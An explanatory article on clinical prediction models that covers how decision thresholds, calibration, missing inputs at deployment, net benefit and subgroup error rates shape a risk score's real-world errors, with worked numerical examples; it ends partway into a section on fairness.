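# Decision Thresholds and Missing Inputs in Clinical Prediction Models

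## What a clinical prediction model does and how its errors are counted

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will have some event, such as a heart attack, within a stated period. Models of the first kind are called diagnostic and those of the second prognostic. Two prognostic examples are EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying shortly after heart surgery, and QRISK, which estimates the risk of future cardiovascular disease. Developers build some models with traditional regression and others with machine learning. Researchers publish thousands of new models each year, according to the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for studies of such models.

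The estimate is the patient's risk score, from 0 to 100%. The score affects a patient's care only when someone attaches an action to it, usually by setting a decision threshold. The hospital flags patients who score at or above the threshold for an alert, a scan, a prescription or some other step. The threshold affects how many sick patients the hospital misses and how many healthy ones it treats unnecessarily. Those numbers also depend on whether the model has all its data when it runs, and data are often missing on a working ward.

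### From the record to the bedside

Consider a woman of 71 on a surgical ward, two days after an operation. Her electronic record holds her age, her diagnoses, the nurses' latest readings of pulse and blood pressure, and last night's blood tests. At set intervals, software passes some of these to a model that estimates her risk of deteriorating within the next day. Each piece of data that the model uses is an input; statisticians say "predictor" and machine learning engineers say "feature". In logistic regression, a common traditional method, the model multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability:

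risk score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ))

The x's are her inputs, and the b's are numbers that the developers estimated from past patients. Machine learning methods replace the sum with a function that is harder to write down, but they also turn the inputs into one number. Suppose her number is 14%. With a threshold of 10%, the software flags her and a nurse or doctor comes to look, but with a threshold of 20% it doesn't alert anyone.

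RWJBarnabas Health, an American hospital system, runs a chain of this kind. It uses the Deterioration Index, a score from Epic, a large vendor of electronic record software. Automatic notifications go to the rapid response team, the clinicians who attend inpatients in sudden decline. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reported 18% lower mortality with the combination. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, described the same result more cautiously, as an association, and noted that the teams also responded more often. The result applies to the score, the threshold and the response together. It can't be credited to the score alone, because a score can lower mortality only if clinicians act on it.

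Different parties control different parts of a model's design and use. The developer picks the outcome, the inputs and the weights. The vendor of the record software builds the model into the record, decides how often the software gathers the inputs and how it handles missing values, and may also suggest a threshold. The hospital decides which patients to score, what threshold to use on its own wards, who receives the flag and what that person should do. One organisation can hold several of these roles. Epic is both developer and vendor of the Deterioration Index, and a hospital that builds and installs its own model holds all three roles.

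A hospital need not use the threshold a developer suggests. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) argued in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* that the threshold is not part of the model, because one model can serve several decisions. A surgeon would normally require a higher predicted risk to perform an invasive operation than a doctor would to order an MRI scan. Under the TRIPOD+AI guideline, developers who suggest a threshold should explain how they arrived at it.

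### Counting the errors at two thresholds

In this example, 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The model gives each patient a risk score, and the hospital later learns who was ill. The table shows the model's results at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Ill and flagged (found) | Ill, not flagged (missed) | Not ill but flagged (false alarms) | Not ill, not flagged | Sensitivity | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | Positive predictive value |
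|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 80 | 20 | 180 | 720 | 80% | 20% | 20% | 31% |
| Higher | 50 | 50 | 45 | 855 | 50% | 50% | 5% | 53% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. At the lower threshold, it flags 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the share of these patients whom the model misses, so the two rates always sum to 100%. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom the model flags. At the lower threshold, it flags 180 of 900, or 20%. Many papers instead report specificity, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate. Here it is 80% at the lower threshold and 95% at the higher one.

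Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. At the lower threshold, the model flags 260 people, of whom 80 (31%) are ill. At the higher threshold, it flags 95, of whom 50 (53%) are ill. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) stresses that sensitivity is conditional on the outcome, which nobody knows when the score appears, while positive predictive value is conditional on the flag. Positive predictive value is therefore the figure that matters to a nurse who has just received a flag.

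The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common the disease is. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients were ill, and sensitivity and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the lower threshold would produce 16 correct flags and 196 false alarms, so fewer than 8% of the flags would be correct. This share can fall when a hospital moves an unchanged model from a high-risk clinic to a general ward.

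Of the 165 patients between the two thresholds, 30 are ill. A hospital that chooses the lower threshold finds those 30 but also accepts 135 more false alarms, or 4.5 for each extra patient found. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on these counts and on the harm ratio, which is the harm of acting on a patient without the disease divided by the benefit of acting on one with it.

Real models behave the same way. ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and Wynants and colleagues tabulated its results at eight thresholds. At a threshold of 6%, its sensitivity was 98% and its positive predictive value was 64%. At 20%, these were 93% and 76%, and at 50%, 76% and 85%. A model's sensitivity therefore depends on the threshold, so a brochure that quotes it without the threshold is incomplete.

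### What AUROC and calibration add

Developers most often quote the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it. For a yes-or-no outcome, the C statistic is the same quantity. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and both rows of the table are points on a single curve. If the scores of ill and healthy patients are each roughly bell-shaped, a curve through those two points has an area of about 0.88. The 100 ill and 900 healthy patients form 90,000 ill-healthy pairs, and the ill patient has the higher score in about 79,000 of them.

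Moving the threshold doesn't change those pairs, because the hospital is only cutting the same risk-ranked list of 1,000 patients in a different place. The AUROC is 0.88 whether the hospital misses 20 patients or 50, so nobody can work out from it how many patients the hospital will miss.

Van Calster and colleagues gave a more extreme example, using ADNEX in 894 women with an ovarian tumour, of whom 434 had cancer. The model had an AUROC of 0.91. At a 10% threshold, it detected 414 cancers and missed 20, with 164 false alarms. If every woman's score were divided by 100, the ranking and therefore the AUROC would stay the same, but no score would exceed 1%, so the same threshold would miss all 434 cancers. Partly for this reason, they concluded that no AUROC value shows that a model is useful.

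Milder versions of the divide-by-100 example happen in practice. *Development of a machine learning model* (Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) describes two models built to predict which planned-surgery patients at a London hospital trust would need intensive care. For the simpler model, AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.91 on past records to 0.88 on live data, but sensitivity fell from 55% to 39%. The live test lasted three weeks and included only 81 intensive care admissions, so the 39% is imprecise (95% confidence interval 29% to 49%), but even the upper end of the interval is below the earlier 55%.

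The division by 100 destroys calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the patients scored at 20% have the disease. A threshold of 10% means a 10% risk only if the model is calibrated around that value. ADNEX was somewhat miscalibrated in the 894 women, who had 23% more cancers than its scores implied. Van Calster and colleagues corrected the scores with a standard adjustment that keeps the ranking, so AUROC could not change, but sensitivity rose while specificity and positive predictive value fell.

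Published studies often leave out these other measures. A 2025 review, *Risk prediction models for cancer therapy related cardiac dysfunction*, covered 51 newly developed models for predicting heart damage from cancer treatment. Developers reported the C statistic for 94% of the models, any measure of calibration for 27%, and threshold-based measures such as sensitivity or positive predictive value for 29%. A hospital relying on those papers would usually know how well a model ranks patients but seldom how many it would miss. Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every validation report AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot of the scores of patients with and without the outcome, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, which weighs patients found against false alarms.

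### When an input is missing

All these figures describe a model running on particular data. Suppose a man arrives in the emergency department at 14:00 with a fever and low blood pressure. A nurse draws blood at 14:10, and the hospital's model computes his score at 14:30. One of the model's inputs is lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, but the laboratory doesn't release his result until 15:05, so the model has to run without it. Running a model on patients for whom some of the inputs it was validated with are unavailable is called partial-feature deployment.

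The software can add its own delay. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, a 2026 study, describes a live model at the University of California, Los Angeles, that predicts death after surgery. The system refreshed its patient list every 15 minutes but extracted clinical inputs only every six hours. A laboratory result that arrived just after one extraction could take nearly six hours to reach the model.

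The lactate result is later added to the man's record, with little to show that it was missing when the model calculated his score. Anyone who downloads the record a year later will test the model on an input it did not have, unless they compare the time of the result with the time of the score.

So the stage at which data are missing matters. In *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues (2025) distinguished three stages.

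- **Development.** The past records from which developers estimate the weights have gaps. Some patients decline to state their race, doctors skip a costly test for many patients, and clinicians differ in what they write down. The developers do know how each patient fared.
- **Validation.** The records on which researchers measure the model's performance have gaps too, and how the researchers treat them affects every error rate they report. Many have simply dropped the incomplete patients. In a 2014 review of 78 validation studies, *External validation of multivariable prediction models*, 64% analysed only patients with complete data, or appeared to, and 54% made no explicit mention of missing data.
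- **Use.** A new patient lacks an input, and nobody yet knows the outcome. Someone has to have decided beforehand what the software does next. Some models return no score: PREDICT v3, which estimates survival in breast cancer, could not score about a quarter of the patients in one dataset of a 2026 study, *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models*, because mandatory inputs were missing. Others fill in an estimated value or switch to a formula that does without the input.

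The amount of missing data can differ sharply between stages. At the London trust, preassessment and booking forms were 85–95% complete in the past records but only 45–55% complete when the models ran live, because staff had not yet filled them in. Laboratory results were 90–95% complete in both. Hunter and colleagues' fuller model, which used the forms, forecast demand for intensive care beds better than the simpler model on past records, but the simpler model did better on live data at all three of the trust's sites.

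Values are also missing for different reasons. A pending lactate means that a clinician was worried enough to order the test, while a lactate that nobody ordered may mean that the patient looked well, but the software receives a blank in both cases.

Developers have often chosen how to handle missing data in development and validation without considering deployment. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, found in simulations that commonly used combinations of methods across the three stages give biased estimates of how a model will perform in use. Under TRIPOD+AI, developers should now describe how users should handle unavailable inputs, but only three of the 30 studies in a 2025 review, *A systematic review of machine learning-based prognostic models for acute pancreatitis*, did so. For most such models, the vendor or the hospital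 has to decide what to do when an input is unavailable.

A hospital preparing to use a model first sets the threshold, then measures the error rates in different groups of patients and decides what to do where they differ. Next it plans for missing inputs and tests the threshold with inputs missing. Finally, it tries the model on its own live data and monitors it after launch.

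## Choosing the decision threshold

Patients get the scan or the drug only if their predicted risk is above the threshold, so the threshold should be set at the risk where acting and not acting are equally good. In a 1975 paper on treatment decisions, Pauker and Kassirer showed how to find that risk, and later methods build on their work.

### From consequences to a threshold

Suppose a patient has a probability p of being ill. Acting on an ill patient brings a benefit B, compared with leaving that patient alone. Acting on a healthy patient does harm H, again compared with leaving the patient alone. On average, acting is the better choice when

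p × B > (1 − p) × H

At the threshold t the two sides are equal, which gives

t / (1 − t) = H / B

The left-hand side is the odds of illness at the threshold, and the right-hand side is the harm ratio. A doctor who thinks that failing to treat an ill patient is nine times as bad as treating a healthy one has a harm ratio of 1/9 and so a threshold of 10%. A harm ratio of 1/4 gives a threshold of 20%. If the two errors are equally bad, the ratio is 1 and the threshold is 50%. Disease prevalence does not appear in the formula because it already affects each patient's p.

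*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that B and H are both differences between outcomes. The benefit of finding a cancer is how much better the patient does than if it had been missed. This is smaller than the whole harm of a missed cancer because some patients do badly even when doctors find the disease early.

Wynants and colleagues calculated a threshold for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. They measured harm as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness, which they put at 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer found and treated, 5 for a benign tumour removed unnecessarily, and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. The benefit of finding a cancer is 95 − 15 = 80, and the harm of a false alarm is 5. The harm ratio is therefore 5/80, or 1/16, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

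For a prognostic model, the benefit usually depends on how well a preventive treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If a heart attack and the side effect are equally bad, the threshold is 10%, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug instead lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. When the two outcomes are equally bad, the threshold is the risk of the side effect divided by the relative reduction in the risk of the event. For a patient who considers the side effect twice as bad as the heart attack, the threshold doubles, to 20% in the first example.

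Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that it is easy to count the risk of a bad outcome twice when setting a threshold. Some models predict whether a patient has a disease, and others predict the bad outcome that treatment should prevent. Suppose 30% of untreated patients with a disease have the bad outcome, and the treatment is the weaker drug above. The threshold for the probability of disease is then 1% / (10% × 30%), or 33%. If the model instead predicts the bad outcome, its score already accounts for the 30%, so the correct threshold is 1% / 10%, or 10%. A hospital that used 33% would withhold the drug from many patients it would help.

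Some decisions need two thresholds. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer considered a doctor who can order a further test before deciding whether to treat. They derived a lower threshold, below which the doctor should neither test nor treat, and an upper one, above which the doctor should treat without testing. The doctor should test only when the patient's risk falls between the two. A hospital can use a risk score in the same way, for example by sending patients in the middle band for a scan.

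Other decisions need no fixed threshold. Wynants and colleagues describe as a myth the idea that risk groups are more useful than the risk itself. A woman with a 30% risk of cancer may be labelled "low risk" if the threshold is above 30%. A couple deciding about fertility treatment can weigh their own estimated chance of pregnancy and set their own threshold. In an emergency department, there is little time to discuss individual risks, so groups tied to agreed actions are more practical.

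### Net benefit and decision curves

The formula gives a threshold but doesn't show how much good the model does at that threshold. For that, Vickers and Elkin proposed net benefit in *Decision curve analysis* (2006):

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of ill patients flagged, FP the number of healthy patients flagged, and n the total number of patients. Multiplying false alarms by the harm ratio, t/(1 − t), converts them to the same unit as ill patients found, and the formula then subtracts them. The calculation needs only a value for t and the data used to test the model.

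In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the lower threshold found 80 of the 100 ill patients with 180 false alarms, and the higher one found 50 with 45 false alarms. If clinicians would act at a 10% risk, each false alarm counts as a ninth of a patient found:

- lower threshold: 0.080 − 0.180 × 1/9 = 0.060
- higher threshold: 0.050 − 0.045 × 1/9 = 0.045

The lower threshold is better. If the action is more dangerous and clinicians would act only at a 30% risk, each false alarm counts as 3/7 of a patient found:

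- lower threshold: 0.080 − 0.180 × 3/7 = 0.003
- higher threshold: 0.050 − 0.045 × 3/7 = 0.031

Now the higher threshold is better, although the model and the patients are the same. The two thresholds are equally good when the benefit of finding 30 more patients equals the harm of 135 more false alarms, which corresponds to a harm ratio of 1/4.5 and a t of about 18%.

A net benefit of 0.060 is equivalent to finding six ill patients in every 100 with no false alarms. The highest possible value is the prevalence, here 0.100. A model's net benefit is most informative when compared with that of acting on everyone or acting on no one, the two options a hospital has without a model. Acting on no one always has a net benefit of 0. In the example, acting on everyone has a net benefit of 0 when t is 10% and −0.286 when t is 30%.

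Where doctors currently treat everyone, Vickers and colleagues recommend expressing the gain as unnecessary interventions avoided. At a t of 10%, missing one ill patient counts as much as treating nine healthy ones. Using the lower threshold avoids treating 720 healthy patients but misses 20 ill ones, so the net reduction is 720 − (20 × 9) = 540 unnecessary interventions, or 54 per 100 patients.

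A decision curve plots net benefit against t, with separate lines for the model, acting on everyone and acting on no one. At each point on the model's line, t is the threshold for flagging patients and also sets the weight given to false alarms. Vickers and colleagues drew a decision curve for a hypothetical model that helps decide which men with a raised prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker, should have a biopsy. The model was the best option except at thresholds below 2 or 3%, where biopsying every man was slightly better. They stopped the curve at 20% because they thought it unreasonable to require a higher risk than that before accepting a biopsy.

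*Developing a practical machine learning model to predict post implantation syndrome* (2026) describes a model for predicting a complication of aortic aneurysm repair. At a 20% threshold, the model's net benefit was 6.7 per 100 patients in one validation set and 5.9 in a later one. Treating everyone had a net benefit of −4.0 per 100, so it was worse than treating no one at the harm ratio implied by that threshold.

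### What other rules assume

Developers often choose thresholds by statistical rules without mentioning harm, but each rule still gives some weight to a false alarm. The table compares the two thresholds in the 1,000-patient example using three of these rules and net benefit.

| Rule | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Better row | Harm ratio implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most patients classified correctly | 80.0% | 90.5% | Higher | 1 |
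| Maximum Youden index | 0.60 | 0.45 | Lower | 1/9, the odds of disease |
| Maximum F1 | 0.44 | 0.51 | Higher | Varies with the model |
| Net benefit, t = 10% | 0.060 | 0.045 | Lower | 1/9 |
| Net benefit, t = 30% | 0.003 | 0.031 | Higher | 3/7 |

Many programs use a threshold of 0.5, flagging a patient when illness is more likely than not. With a calibrated model, this rule classifies the most patients correctly, but it treats a missed patient and a false alarm as equally bad, which is itself a judgement about harm. When a disease is uncommon, the rule can also favour flagging nobody. In the example, doing so would classify 90% of patients correctly, more than the lower threshold would. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens* (2026), a study of a model for detecting the drug-resistant bacterium MRSA, uses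 0.50 as a "neutral" reference point. The paper also states that this weights both errors equally and that 0.50 is not a clinical boundary.

**Youden's index** is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which equals sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. Sensitivity is a share of the ill patients, and the false-positive rate is a share of the healthy ones. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, finding one more of them raises sensitivity by 1/100, while one more false alarm raises the false-positive rate by only 1/900. The index therefore gives a false alarm one-ninth the weight of an ill patient found. In general, the implied harm ratio is the odds of disease, and the threshold that maximizes the index for a calibrated model is the prevalence. That threshold would be the same whether a positive result led to a blood test or to major surgery. The rule remains common. *Development and validation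 of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* (2025), which also plots decision curves, describes choosing a threshold by Youden's index "as is usual".

**Maximum F1.** F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. It equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where FN is the number of ill patients missed. Healthy patients whom the model doesn't flag don't affect it. Flagging one more patient with risk p adds, on average, 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if p is more than half the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half the highest F1 that the model can reach. A more accurate model has a higher threshold, even if the disease and the treatment are unchanged.

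**Fixed sensitivity.** A hospital may insist on finding at least 90% of cancers. Van Calster and colleagues see no decision-analytic basis for such a target, though they grant that it sounds reasonable. Their reason is that the threshold that achieves it depends on the prevalence and the specificity. The target sets no limit on false alarms. In the 1,000-patient example, at 80% sensitivity, there were 2.25 false alarms for each ill patient found when 100 patients were ill, and more than 12 when only 20 were.

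Wynants and colleagues argue that a statistician can't calculate the best threshold from the data alone, because the data show how many errors of each kind a threshold produces but not how bad those errors are. A threshold calculated this way also varies by chance between samples from the same population, especially when the samples are small.

Their results for ADNEX show how much the choice matters. The last column of the table below applies their harm figures to their error rates for a group in which 41% of women had cancer.

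| Threshold | A reason to choose it | Sensitivity | Specificity | Deaths or severe illness per 100 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Harm ratio of 1/16 | 98% | 61% | 8.0 |
| 10% | Common recommendation for ADNEX | 97% | 70% | 8.0 |
| 20% | Harm ratio of 1/4 | 93% | 80% | 9.0 |
| 31% | Fewest misclassified women | 88% | 85% | 10.5 |
| 41% | Prevalence | 83% | 88% | 12.1 |
| 50% | Default | 76% | 90% | 14.3 |

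The 31% threshold misclassifies the fewest women, but with these harm figures, about 2.5 more women in every 100 die or become severely ill than at the 6% threshold. At the default threshold of 50%, more than six more do. The ranking depends on the harm figures, and a surgeon who considered unnecessary operations more dangerous would get different results.

### Fitting the threshold to the staff

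A hospital may also set the threshold by the number of alerts its staff can answer. Data scientists at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto discuss this with clinicians before a model goes live, showing them the consequences of several thresholds and letting them choose. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the process with a hypothetical project that has 930 cases over ten months.

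| Threshold | How they chose it | Alerts | Patients found | Patients missed | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58.6% | Two alerts per patient found | 72 | 39 | 166 | 19% | 54% |
| 19.2% | Youden's index | 494 | 154 | 51 | 75% | 31% |
| 18.2% | Three alerts per patient found | 520 | 162 | 43 | 79% | 31% |

Suppose the model predicts death and each alert recommends a palliative care consultation. If specialists are scarce, the team might choose the top row, with about seven alerts a month, and accept that it will miss four patients in five. If the ward team first checks whether each flagged patient needs a consultation, it might choose the middle row, with about 49 alerts a month. This spares the specialists but gives the ward team more work. Yan and colleagues add that an algorithm can't achieve its potential if nobody has time to respond to its alerts.

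The number of alerts per patient found is an average over all flagged patients, most of whom score well above the threshold, so it shouldn't be read as a threshold. In the bottom row, about one alert in three is correct, but the threshold is 18.2%. If the model is well calibrated, only about one in five or six of the patients who score close to 18.2% has the outcome. A team that will accept no more than three alerts per patient found, even among the lowest-scoring patients it flags, should set the threshold at 33%.

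Capacity alone is a weak basis for a threshold. If a team always visits the ten highest-scoring patients, the tenth might have a 3% risk on a quiet day and a 25% risk on a busy one. The team would visit some patients who don't need it on the quiet day and miss some who do on the busy day. Limited capacity can still be a good reason to raise the threshold. Wynants and colleagues note that false positives do more harm where waiting lists are long, because they delay treatment for patients who need it.

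A hospital can keep the two questions apart by first choosing the threshold from the consequences, then calculating how much net benefit is lost to the shortage. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers provide formulas for the net benefit a hospital can achieve with limited resources, such as when a model guides admission to intensive care and only three beds are free. Managers can subtract this from the unconstrained net benefit to see what they would gain from more beds or staff.

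### Thresholds on miscalibrated scores

Setting the threshold from the harm ratio assumes that the score equals the patient's true risk. Suppose a model's scores are twice the true risk, and the hospital sets the threshold at 20% because its clinicians' harm ratio is 1/4. A patient with a true risk of 12% scores 24%, so the software flags him. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, a correct flag brings 4 units of benefit, and acting on this patient has an expected benefit of 0.12 × 4 = 0.48 and an expected harm of 0.88. Expected harm also exceeds expected benefit for every other patient whose true risk is between 10% and 20%, and the software flags them too. The hospital is acting at a true risk of 10%, as though its harm ratio were 1/9.

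If a model's scores are twice the true risk, clinicians who want to act at a 20% risk could raise the threshold to 40%, or halve the scores and keep the threshold at 20%. Correcting the scores is usually better, since clinicians may also read them directly or use them for a second decision.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes an error of about this size. It compares two British models for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease: QRISK2-2011 and a version of the American Framingham score adapted by NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. Researchers had tested both on 2 million patients. The AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment,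 and NICE Framingham 206.

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, investigated when miscalibration makes a model worse than having none. They simulated 500,000 patients for each of many combinations of prevalence, AUROC and type of miscalibration. Miscalibration always lowered net benefit. Net benefit could fall below that of treating everyone when the model underestimated risk and the threshold was below the prevalence, or below that of treating no one when the model overestimated risk and the threshold was above the prevalence. It fell less for models with a high AUROC and for thresholds close to the prevalence.

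They found the same pattern in real patients. A model built on data from 150 men in Norway predicted whether the lymph nodes left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer contained only benign tissue, in which case surgery would bring no benefit. In 315 men in Indiana, its low scores were too low and its high scores were too high. At thresholds up to 15%, using the model was worse than assuming every man had only benign tissue, and at thresholds from 65 to 90%, it was worse than assuming none did. After the researchers recalibrated the scores, the model was no longer worse than either assumption.

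### Which measures to report

Some popular measures are also a poor guide to choosing a model, because they can rank a miscalibrated model above a corrected one. At a threshold of 10%, Van Calster and colleagues' corrected version of ADNEX detected about 13 more cancers than the miscalibrated original and raised about 105 more false alarms. One cancer found is worth nine false alarms at that threshold, so net benefit rose slightly, from 0.443 to 0.444. But Youden's index fell from 0.60 to 0.40, F1 from 0.82 to 0.76, and the share of women classified correctly from 79% to 69%.

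Statisticians call a measure proper if, on average, no model can do better on it than one whose probabilities are correct. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), the final version of this guidance, assesses whether 32 measures are proper and whether each measures either statistical performance or the value of decisions without mixing the two. Seventeen meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and F1 meets neither. Measures that count correct and incorrect classifications are improper unless the threshold equals 50% or the prevalence, and clinicians seldom have a reason to use either threshold.

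In the earlier version, Van Calster and colleagues advise against reporting overall accuracy, Youden's index, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. Developers often prefer this last measure to AUROC for rare diseases, but like F1, it does not count the healthy patients whom the model correctly does not flag. Van Calster and colleagues accept sensitivity and specificity as descriptive measures if a paper reports both, and likewise the positive and negative predictive values. They say none of these should replace the four measures and plots they consider essential, which include net benefit.

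A hospital needs sensitivity to know how many patients it will miss, and the number of alerts to plan its staffing. Net benefit combines the two kinds of error into one figure, which hides both counts. Reporting counts at several thresholds beside the decision curve solves this problem. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* (2026) does this, giving the consequences per 1,000 patients at thresholds of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30%, and at the threshold from Youden's index.

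### When nobody agrees on the harm ratio

The main objection to this approach is that nobody knows the harm ratio. Reliable figures for costs and benefits are rare, and those from one hospital may not apply at another. Doctors and patients also value outcomes differently. Asking people directly doesn't always help. *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?* (2024) asked physicians what probability of a blood clot they would consider high in a hospital inpatient, and the largest number of patients they would treat to prevent one clot. The researchers excluded answers of 2,000 and one million to the second question as outliers.

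Expert bodies also disagree about where to set the threshold. In 2013, American cardiology societies lowered the risk at which they recommended preventive treatment for cardiovascular disease, and a later guideline from the US Preventive Services Task Force raised it. Wynants and colleagues use this case to argue against the third myth they discuss, that the threshold is part of the model.

Vickers and colleagues reply that nobody can use a model to make a decision without a threshold. A predicted risk of 40% is no help if no one can say whether that is high or low. Any threshold also implies a harm ratio, whether or not the hospital has discussed one.

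Researchers can judge a model without settling on an exact ratio. They ask clinicians for the largest and smallest number of false alarms they would accept to find one patient with the disease, then examine net benefit between the corresponding thresholds. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from several countries gave a range from 5% (19 false alarms for each cancer found) to 40% (three for every two cancers). Van Calster and colleagues found that the model had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or on no one throughout that range, so it was worth using whichever of those thresholds a clinician preferred.

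Even with a range, the hospital must choose a single number for its software. The ADNEX table suggests that a small mistake barely changes the expected harm. For example, a hospital that used a harm ratio of 1/9 when the right one was 1/16 would set the threshold at 10% instead of 6%, with almost the same expected harm. A large mistake, such as using the default of 50%, would increase it substantially.

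Clinicians may also find it easier to compare two thresholds than to name an exact harm ratio. In the Toronto example, moving from the highest threshold to the middle one produces 422 more alerts and finds 115 more patients, or 2.7 more false alarms for each extra patient found. To choose between the two, the team only has to decide whether finding one more patient is worth 2.7 more false alarms.

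## Measuring how a threshold changes error rates in patient subgroups

A hospital that applies one threshold to everyone can miss a much larger share of ill patients in one group than in another, even when the scores are well calibrated in both groups. An audit therefore has to measure the gap and look for its cause.

### How a calibrated score produces unequal errors

Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 patients in each of two groups, using a model that gives only three different scores. The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups.

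| Risk score | Group A: patients | Group A: ill | Group B: patients | Group B: ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 300 | 15 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 | 100 | 15 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 600 | 180 |
| All | 1,000 | 120 | 1,000 | 210 |

With a threshold of 20%, the hospital flags only the patients who score 30%. Half of group A's ill patients have lower scores, so the hospital misses them. In group B, the hospital misses only 14% of ill patients because most of them score 30%. But 420 healthy patients in group B also score 30%, so that group has far more false alarms than group A.

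| Threshold | Group | Ill patients missed | False-negative rate | False alarms | False-positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A | 60 of 120 | 50% | 140 of 880 | 16% | 30% |
| 20% | B | 30 of 210 | 14% | 420 of 790 | 53% | 30% |
| 10% | A | 30 of 120 | 25% | 310 of 880 | 35% | 22.5% |
| 10% | B | 15 of 210 | 7% | 505 of 790 | 64% | 27.9% |

The gaps arise only because the groups have different numbers of patients at each level of risk, but their size depends on the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% narrows the gap in false-negative rates from 36 to 18 percentage points and the gap in false-positive rates from 37 to 29 points. A threshold below 5% would flag every patient and one above 30% would flag none, so either would remove the gaps but make the model useless.

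AUROC is a poor guide to error rates here. The model ranks patients better in group A (AUROC 0.73) than in group B (0.67), but the hospital misses more patients in group A.

Choosing a threshold is a decision about patients whose risk is close to it, but error rates average over everyone above or below the threshold, including patients whose risk is far from it. Two groups can therefore have different error rates even if the hospital treats patients with the same risk in the same way. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality and concludes that these differences reflect the groups' risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions.

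Real models show similar gaps. Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested a model that predicts whether a hospital will admit an emergency patient. Across 77,481 visits, its AUROC was 0.81 for patients aged 65 or over and for younger patients. But at a shared threshold of 34.9%, sensitivity was 86.6% in older patients and 74.7% in younger ones, and the false-positive rates were 43.8% and 31.6%, respectively. The hospital had admitted 56% of the older patients and 31% of the younger ones. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate each differed by less than two percentage points between men and women.

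Sutariya and Petersen (2025) give an example from radiology in their description of *meval*, a software toolbox for subgroup analysis. One label their model predicts is whether a chest X-ray shows no abnormality. The model's AUROC for this label did not differ significantly between racial groups, but its specificity did. Black and White patients had similar ROC curves, but the same threshold put them at different points on those curves.

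Prevalence alone doesn't always predict which group will have the higher sensitivity and false-positive rate. In *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*, Markus compared men and women in a Dutch primary care database. Readmission within 30 days and dementia within five years were both more common in men. Women had lower sensitivity and a lower false-positive rate in the readmission model, as the two-group example would suggest, but both were higher for women in the dementia model, possibly because it overestimated their risk. The paper measured calibration with the Brier score, which can't confirm this explanation because it also depends on how well the model ranks patients by risk.

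### What Chouldechova's identity rules out

Some of these gaps are unavoidable. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that prevalence, positive predictive value and the two error rates are linked at any threshold:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

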